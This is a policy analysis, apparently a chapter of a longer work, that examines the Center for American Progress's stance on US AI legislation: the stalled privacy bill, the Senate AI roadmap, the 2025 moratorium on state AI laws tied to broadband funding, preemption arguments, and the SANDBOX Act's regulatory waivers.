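Two days later the committee canceled its session moments before the start. The Record reported opposition from both privacy groups and Republican leaders (*As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled*, 2024). Many Republicans objected to letting individuals sue. Removing the civil rights section had therefore lost the bill supporters on the left without winning over its opponents on the right. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

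### The roadmap and CAP's response

The four senators had released their roadmap on May 15, 2024, while APRA still contained its algorithm provisions. CAP responded the same day with a statement in Gaspard's name, *Congress Must Go Beyond the AI Roadmap To Truly Protect Americans*. Gaspard welcomed the bipartisan agreement that Congress should set rules, and especially the support for a privacy law. The working group supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" that would cover consent, security and data brokers and limit how much data companies collect. But the roadmap's passage on privacy did not mention APRA or a right to opt out of algorithmic decisions.

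The senators were most specific about money. They wanted at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense, as soon as possible, and they listed the agencies, accounts and bills that should receive it. All four acknowledged that they would have to persuade their colleagues to spend so much in an election year, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). Gaspard's statement did not discuss the figure, but in an interview for Nover's *Chuck Schumer's light-touch plan for AI*, Conner called it a "detailed wish list" for upcoming funding bills. He thought most other sections were "light on details," and the text supports his view. On regulation, the senators mostly encouraged committees to "consider," "explore" or "review" issues.

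Gaspard said that the roadmap identified only one use of AI that should be prohibited, social scoring, in which a government rates citizens by their behavior. He was right that the senators named no other use for a ban, but they asked committees only to consider banning social scoring, which is weaker than he suggested. His statement left out the next item, in which they asked committees to review whether other uses "should be either extremely limited or banned." They also supported action against AI-generated sexual images of children, though that concerns illegal content more than a use of AI.

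The two sides were further apart on high-risk uses. The senators started from existing law and wanted regulators to get the information they need to enforce it. They wanted committees to look for gaps and add case-by-case requirements "if necessary." They acknowledged, on bias, that "some have concerns about the potential for disparate impact," and they asked committees to work out when a requirement to test before release would be warranted.

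Gaspard wanted discriminatory tools banned, "full stop." In any framework, he also wanted prohibitions or restrictions considered for automated firing, life-and-death health care decisions and the federal government's use of AI. His ban is simpler than the one in CAP's proposal. Almost any statistical tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and under the disparate-impact approach that Shahi and Conner favor, a tool's legality depends on whether the company can justify the difference. A ban with no exceptions would have to define bias very carefully.

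Nelson was much harsher. In a statement collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), she called the roadmap the product of a "year-long, closed-door process," "whittled down by compromise." She gave the statement under her title at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, so it was her own view and not CAP's. Her disappointment is understandable, because most of the consensus on principles she had described in October did not carry over into the senators' recommendations. Of her seven points, the senators clearly endorsed a privacy law and the use of AI for national security. They left notice to users for committees to consider and proposed no general right to opt out of AI systems.

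### Why the senators left the bills to committees

Sprunt (2024) reported for NPR that Schumer ruled out one large AI package and wanted each committee to work on the parts it knew best. In his *Floor Remarks on the Release of the Roadmap for AI Policy*, Schumer reasoned that committees write the Senate's legislation anyway and that the Senate should not hold back bills that were ready before others. He also urged humility, since Congress had long experience with health and defense but little with AI.

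This was a retreat from December, when he had spoken of drafting "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation." The senators had also justified their working group by pointing out that AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction, yet they were now handing it back to the committees. That arrangement can produce a bill on election deepfakes, but it is poorly suited to a law that needs several committees to agree, such as the kind CAP wanted, with common duties for every sector and one regulator to write the rules.

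Conner's main complaint, he told Nover, was that the long process had left little time that year for anything except funding bills and possibly APRA. "Whether that was the plan all along is an open question," he added. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further and called the forums a stalling tactic. Conner did not offer evidence that anyone intended the delay, and a simpler explanation is that the four senators could not agree on stricter rules. He was right about the lack of time, and even APRA did not pass.

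### The House report and what Congress enacted

In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force published its own report on AI, and CAP responded much more warmly this time. In *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nelson, now speaking for CAP, praised the report's attention to civil rights, responsible use of AI by federal agencies, and the duties of developers and deployers. She concluded that the next Congress must pass AI legislation.

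The House members were hardly closer to CAP's proposed law than the senators had been. They too recommended an incremental approach that relied on existing regulators for each sector, though they treated civil rights more fully. CAP now had less reason to hold out for something stronger, because Donald Trump had won the presidential election and Republicans were about to control both chambers. Nelson commended the "good faith conversations" between the parties at a time when, she said, technology executives were "starting to call the shots in Washington."

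Neither document was a bill, so one can only match later laws to their recommendations. The Congress that received them ended in January 2025 without passing a general privacy law, a system for regulating AI risks or the emergency funding. It also did not enact three bills on AI in elections that a Senate committee took up the day the roadmap was released. The senators had asked whether the Pentagon should notify Congress about autonomous weapons, and the defense act of December 2024 requires annual reports on those the Pentagon approves and deploys. They had also supported legislation on intimate deepfakes, which Congress passed in 2025 as the Take It Down Act. The House voted for the moratorium on state AI laws three days after Trump signed that act.

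## Why they oppose blocking state AI laws and waiving federal rules

On May 22, 2025, the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. CAP opposed it from the start, but its most detailed work covers the Senate version, which Republicans had to redesign to satisfy a budget rule.

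### The budget rule and the "AI pause"

Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end debate. The Byrd rule bars provisions from these bills if they do not affect the budget or affect it only incidentally, so a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have been excluded.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium on state AI laws to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states $42.45 billion to bring internet service to underserved areas. His June 25 draft added $500 million to BEAD and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause," though it still lasted ten years. Cruz said that only states that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. His office told Broadband Breakfast that the government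 had already legally committed all the older funds to the states (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025). The office also said the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed that the condition applied only to the new $500 million.

### How the pause could reach all $42.45 billion

Conner and Nicole Alvarez, a senior policy analyst on his team, disagreed in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). Their argument would apply, for example, to a state that has $1 billion from the original program and wants none of the new money.

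They first point to the draft's wording, which withheld money made available "to carry out this section" from any state that did not comply with the pause. Cruz was inserting that wording into the statute that creates the whole BEAD program, so "this section" would naturally include the state's original $1 billion.

Cruz could answer that the government had already obligated that billion. But the draft also referred to "expenditures," which Conner and Alvarez thought officials could read as requiring a second check when the state drew the money down. The word "subgrantee" could add a third, because states spend BEAD money by passing it on to the companies and other bodies that build the networks. The state might therefore have its billion obligated and still be unable to pay anyone to lay cable.

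The draft also let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, take back grants from states that did not comply. Every state would have to certify its compliance in its regular reports, even if it had refused the new money. If NTIA rejected the certification, the state could not spend its funds. If NTIA took back the billion and offered it again, that would be a new obligation, and the pause would clearly apply to it.

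Cruz's reading had some support in the text. The pause covered only states to which the government obligated money "on or after" the date of enactment, and the imaginary state's billion dollars came earlier. On that reading, the state was never under the pause and could not violate it. Conner and Alvarez's best reply is that NTIA would interpret the law first, and a state that disagreed could do little except sue. No state had yet received its full award, so NTIA could also delay approving a state's final plan until the state gave in. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just posted that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI," which is hard to reconcile with an optional program.

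Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI came to much the same conclusion in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025). They thought a court would most likely apply the condition to the full $42.45 billion. They also noted that the draft directly prohibited states from enforcing their AI laws, so loss of funding was not the only penalty. An AI company could therefore probably sue to block a state law, which is hard to describe as a condition of a broadband grant.

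### The redraft and the 99–1 vote

On June 26 Bloomberg reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had told Cruz to rewrite the provision. A new draft appeared the next day. In an update to their article, Conner and Alvarez acknowledged that the draft dealt with the problems they had raised about the existing broadband money, except for one ambiguous phrase. Arnold and Bullock, however, wrote that both of their objections still applied on June 30. CAP may have had little to do with the redraft, since Senator Maria Cantwell had made the same complaint about the $42 billion on the day Cruz released his text.

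Fixing the funding language did not change the policy, which Conner called "deeply flawed and dangerous" in the Center for American Progress' press release on the analysis. Cruz then agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium, but she withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

Alvarez warned against reading the moratorium's defeat as near-unanimous opposition to blocking state AI laws. In her November 2025 report for CAP, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, she attributes the defeat to the drafting and to the awkward changes that reconciliation required. Blackburn's explanation fits this. She said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's online safety and privacy, so she objected to the timing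 more than to preemption.

### What the House version meant for data centers

By the 2026 election campaign, data centers had become unpopular, and many House Republicans were promising that local communities would decide whether to accept them. Conner responded with *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*, a report for CAP's sister organization. He argues that the moratorium those members voted for in 2025 would have taken away most of that local control.

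The House text defined an AI system as any "data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that operates at least partly using AI. Conner thinks this covers data centers, because they house AI hardware and use AI in their own operations. He also cites an exemption for laws that streamline permitting and zoning, which he thinks makes sense only for physical buildings. If he is right, a county could have kept an ordinance speeding up permits for AI data centers, but not one requiring only those centers to report their water use. A reporting rule that applied equally to all heavy water users would probably have survived, because the House exempted generally applicable laws.

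Conner thinks the moratorium would have blocked measures including a New Jersey law requiring special electricity rules for data centers and New York's one-year halt on the largest ones. The National Conference of State Legislatures gave a similar warning in May 2025, before the House voted. However, the moratorium's text never mentions data centers, and some of the procedures it exempts, such as procurement and licensing, can also apply to software. Conner mostly says the moratorium would "likely" have blocked such measures, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

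His charge of hypocrisy is also stronger against the Republicans who voted on the moratorium by itself. The 215 Republicans who voted for the bill on the House floor were voting on a whole tax and budget package. But in committee, Republicans defeated a Democratic amendment to strike only the moratorium, 29–24. John James of Michigan voted against that amendment and later, while running for governor, described his position on data centers as "Number one, local control."

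### What kind of preemption CAP would accept

Alvarez accepts some preemption. She wants Congress to set a federal floor, beginning with bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and a comprehensive privacy law, and to let states go further. Where Congress does override state law, she wants it to do so narrowly and give people enforceable federal protections in return. She cites the 2024 privacy bill as a more thoughtful attempt at preemption, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which dealt only with taxes, as a clear and limited one. The moratorium, by contrast, covered employment, health care, housing and elections, and created no federal protections.

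If federal law set only a minimum, Dana's state could give rejected rental applicants like her the right to have a person reconsider the decision, a right CAP's own proposal leaves out. If Congress barred states from adding to federal law, she would have to wait for Congress to create that right.

Alvarez also thinks a broad ban would be very hard to apply. The moratorium blocked laws that "regulate" AI but allowed those that "facilitate" it, and many laws do both. If a state let hospitals use a diagnostic program as long as a doctor checked the results, a judge would have to decide whether the law mainly permitted the program or restricted it. The Senate version also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws, which Alvarez says could have endangered a Utah law against AI-generated sexual images of children.

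She also calls the moratorium unconstitutional because it intruded on powers the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states. This is her weakest argument against the moratorium as a whole, since Congress can override state regulation of interstate commerce and often does. The argument is more convincing when applied to a state's internal affairs, such as its rules on how its own judges may use AI.

Alvarez's model is the Clean Air Act, which sets national standards and lets states adopt stronger ones. For new cars, however, the law gives states much less freedom than a simple floor would. It generally bars them from writing their own emission standards, but California can ask for a federal waiver, and other states can then copy its rules. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. An AI law built this way would largely resolve the complaint about fifty sets of rules, but 49 states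 would lose the freedom to experiment that she values. California's position also depends on the federal government, and she notes that its clean car and truck programs had federal backing only "until recently."

### The case for one national set of rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also opposes licensing AI, argued for preemption before a House subcommittee in September 2025. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending around the country. Many would define terms such as "high risk" differently, so a small company selling in 20 states might have to follow each state's definition without the lawyers that large companies can afford. He could also cite Democrats, including Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a major state AI law, worried about its costs, and then supported a federal moratorium.

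Alvarez replies that few state AI laws have taken effect and that most of Thierer's thousand bills were never going to pass. She accepts that small companies' worries "may not be baseless," but thinks the largest companies would gain at least as much from preemption. She also blames the industry for the patchwork of state laws, because companies that now want one national standard opposed privacy bills that would have created one. Even if she is right about the cause, that does not make compliance cheaper for small companies. A federal floor might not either, because every state could still add to it.

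She adds that if state laws seriously conflicted, Congress would face pressure to step in, as it did in the 1990s when conflicting court decisions about online platforms led to Section 230. The example is awkward for CAP because Congress resolved that conflict in the platforms' favor.

Thierer's second argument does not depend on the number of state laws. He argues that if California is strict enough and large enough, companies will follow its rules everywhere, and voters in other states will have had no say. In *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports both federal and state safety laws, welcomes the same process. Knapp writes that laws in California, New York and Illinois are becoming a de facto national standard, so the feared patchwork is unlikely to appear. Both are probably right about what is happening, but whether it is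 a problem depends a lot on whether one likes California's rules and whether Congress is likely to write any of its own.

Thierer wants Congress to give federal bodies sole responsibility for the safety of frontier models and to stop states from requiring bias audits or impact assessments. States could still use their ordinary laws to punish harmful uses of AI after the harm occurred. His proposal is more careful than the moratorium, but it would prevent Dana's state from requiring the kind of testing CAP wants before a tool scores anyone.

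Competition with China is the other main argument. Thierer thinks a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies early in the race. Cruz warned, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, that a Chinese victory could mean a world order "built on surveillance and coercion." Alvarez's report does not discuss China, but Conner and two colleagues urged Washington and Beijing, in a September 2026 Center for American Progress report, to explore pacing the most advanced AI so that people could keep control of it despite the competition. Jakub Kraus observes in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Lawfare, 2026) that some policies that help the United States compete with China add rules, such as a bill to require location tracking in advanced chips.

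### The fight after July 2025

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill. By December 2, Majority Leader Steve Scalise was saying the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order directing agencies to act against state AI laws that he thought would hold back innovation. The order also required the Commerce Department to withhold part of the leftover BEAD money from states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allowed. Conner and Alvarez had predicted in June that the department might use broadband funds this way, but expected it to rely on Cruz's statute.

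The White House followed with a legislative blueprint in March 2026. Trump urged Congress to "preempt state AI laws," but Republicans were already divided over data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). According to Conner's data center report, the administration now claims that its preemption plans would leave local control of data centers alone. He suspects the administration has realized how unpopular overriding local control is.

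In August, Knapp warned that the dispute over preemption could block bills that both parties might otherwise pass, such as the FRONTIER Act on advanced models, and he wanted Congress to set the question aside. This would suit CAP because state laws would stay in force while Congress worked. Supporters of preemption would give up their main demand, and companies would face new federal duties on top of state ones.

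Congress had not passed a general preemption law by early December 2026, and the incoming Democratic majorities make a broad moratorium unlikely. But Trump could veto an AI bill that does not preempt state laws, so Democrats who want a federal statute may have to decide how much preemption they would accept to get one.

### The SANDBOX Act's waivers

Cruz also wants to loosen federal rules. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, named after regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules and official supervision. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would run the sandbox created by the bill. The bill's text, listed in the AI-law database AGORA as *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let a company request a temporary waiver of almost any federal regulation or agency guidance that affects a product or business method using AI.

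OSTP would have 14 days to send the application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would have 90 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. If it missed the deadline, OSTP could presume it had no objection. If the agency rejected the application, the company could appeal to OSTP, which could approve the waiver. The company would then sign an agreement on limiting the risks and would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

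Under the bill, OSTP "may proceed" if an agency fails to act on a waiver in time, but it does not have to, and no waiver takes effect without the signed agreement. The consumer group Public Citizen therefore slightly overstates the bill when it says that waivers would be granted automatically in such cases. Waivers could not suspend statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue for actual damages.

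There is a reasonable case for waiving some rules. Kraus notes that many transport rules assume a human driver, and that lenders must explain why they turned down an applicant, which is difficult with some AI models. The Cato Institute credits a California testing program with helping to make driverless cars possible, though it concedes that regulation has not hindered consumer AI much.

Alvarez and Conner oppose the bill in a September 2026 report, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. They argue that it uses innovation as cover for an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation." In 2025, Alvarez had objected that the bill would let AI companies pick the federal rules they wanted suspended.

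The bill's text supports the word "broad." A waived rule need not be about AI. A meatpacker that installed AI cameras could ask for relief from a food safety regulation, and the White House would have the final word. OSTP's director could also propose waivers without a company's request and overrule an agency that refused them. Each year the director would send Congress a list of rules to repeal or amend, and Congress could approve the changes by simple majority, with no filibuster. The director would also have to list any rule that he thought Congress should repeal "for any reason." It is unclear whether those rules would get the same fast track, but if they did, Congress could use the program to repeal regulations that had never been waived for a test of an AI product.

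Agencies must weigh a narrower range of risks than benefits. The risks are dangers to health and safety, unfair or deceptive practices, and economic damage, which the bill defines as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. Losing an apartment because of a faulty score would not fit that definition. An agency could consider discrimination against Dana only as an unfair practice, although she could still sue under fair-housing law.

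Some groups that favor light regulation also want changes. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) calls for better-designed AI sandboxes. Sandbox proposals have also appeared in other bills. In August 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing "AI Sandbox" Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) objected to a sandbox for small businesses in a bill on digital assets. If Congress doesn't pass Cruz's own bill before January, it will lapse, and he would have to reintroduce it in a Senate where a Democrat chairs his committee.
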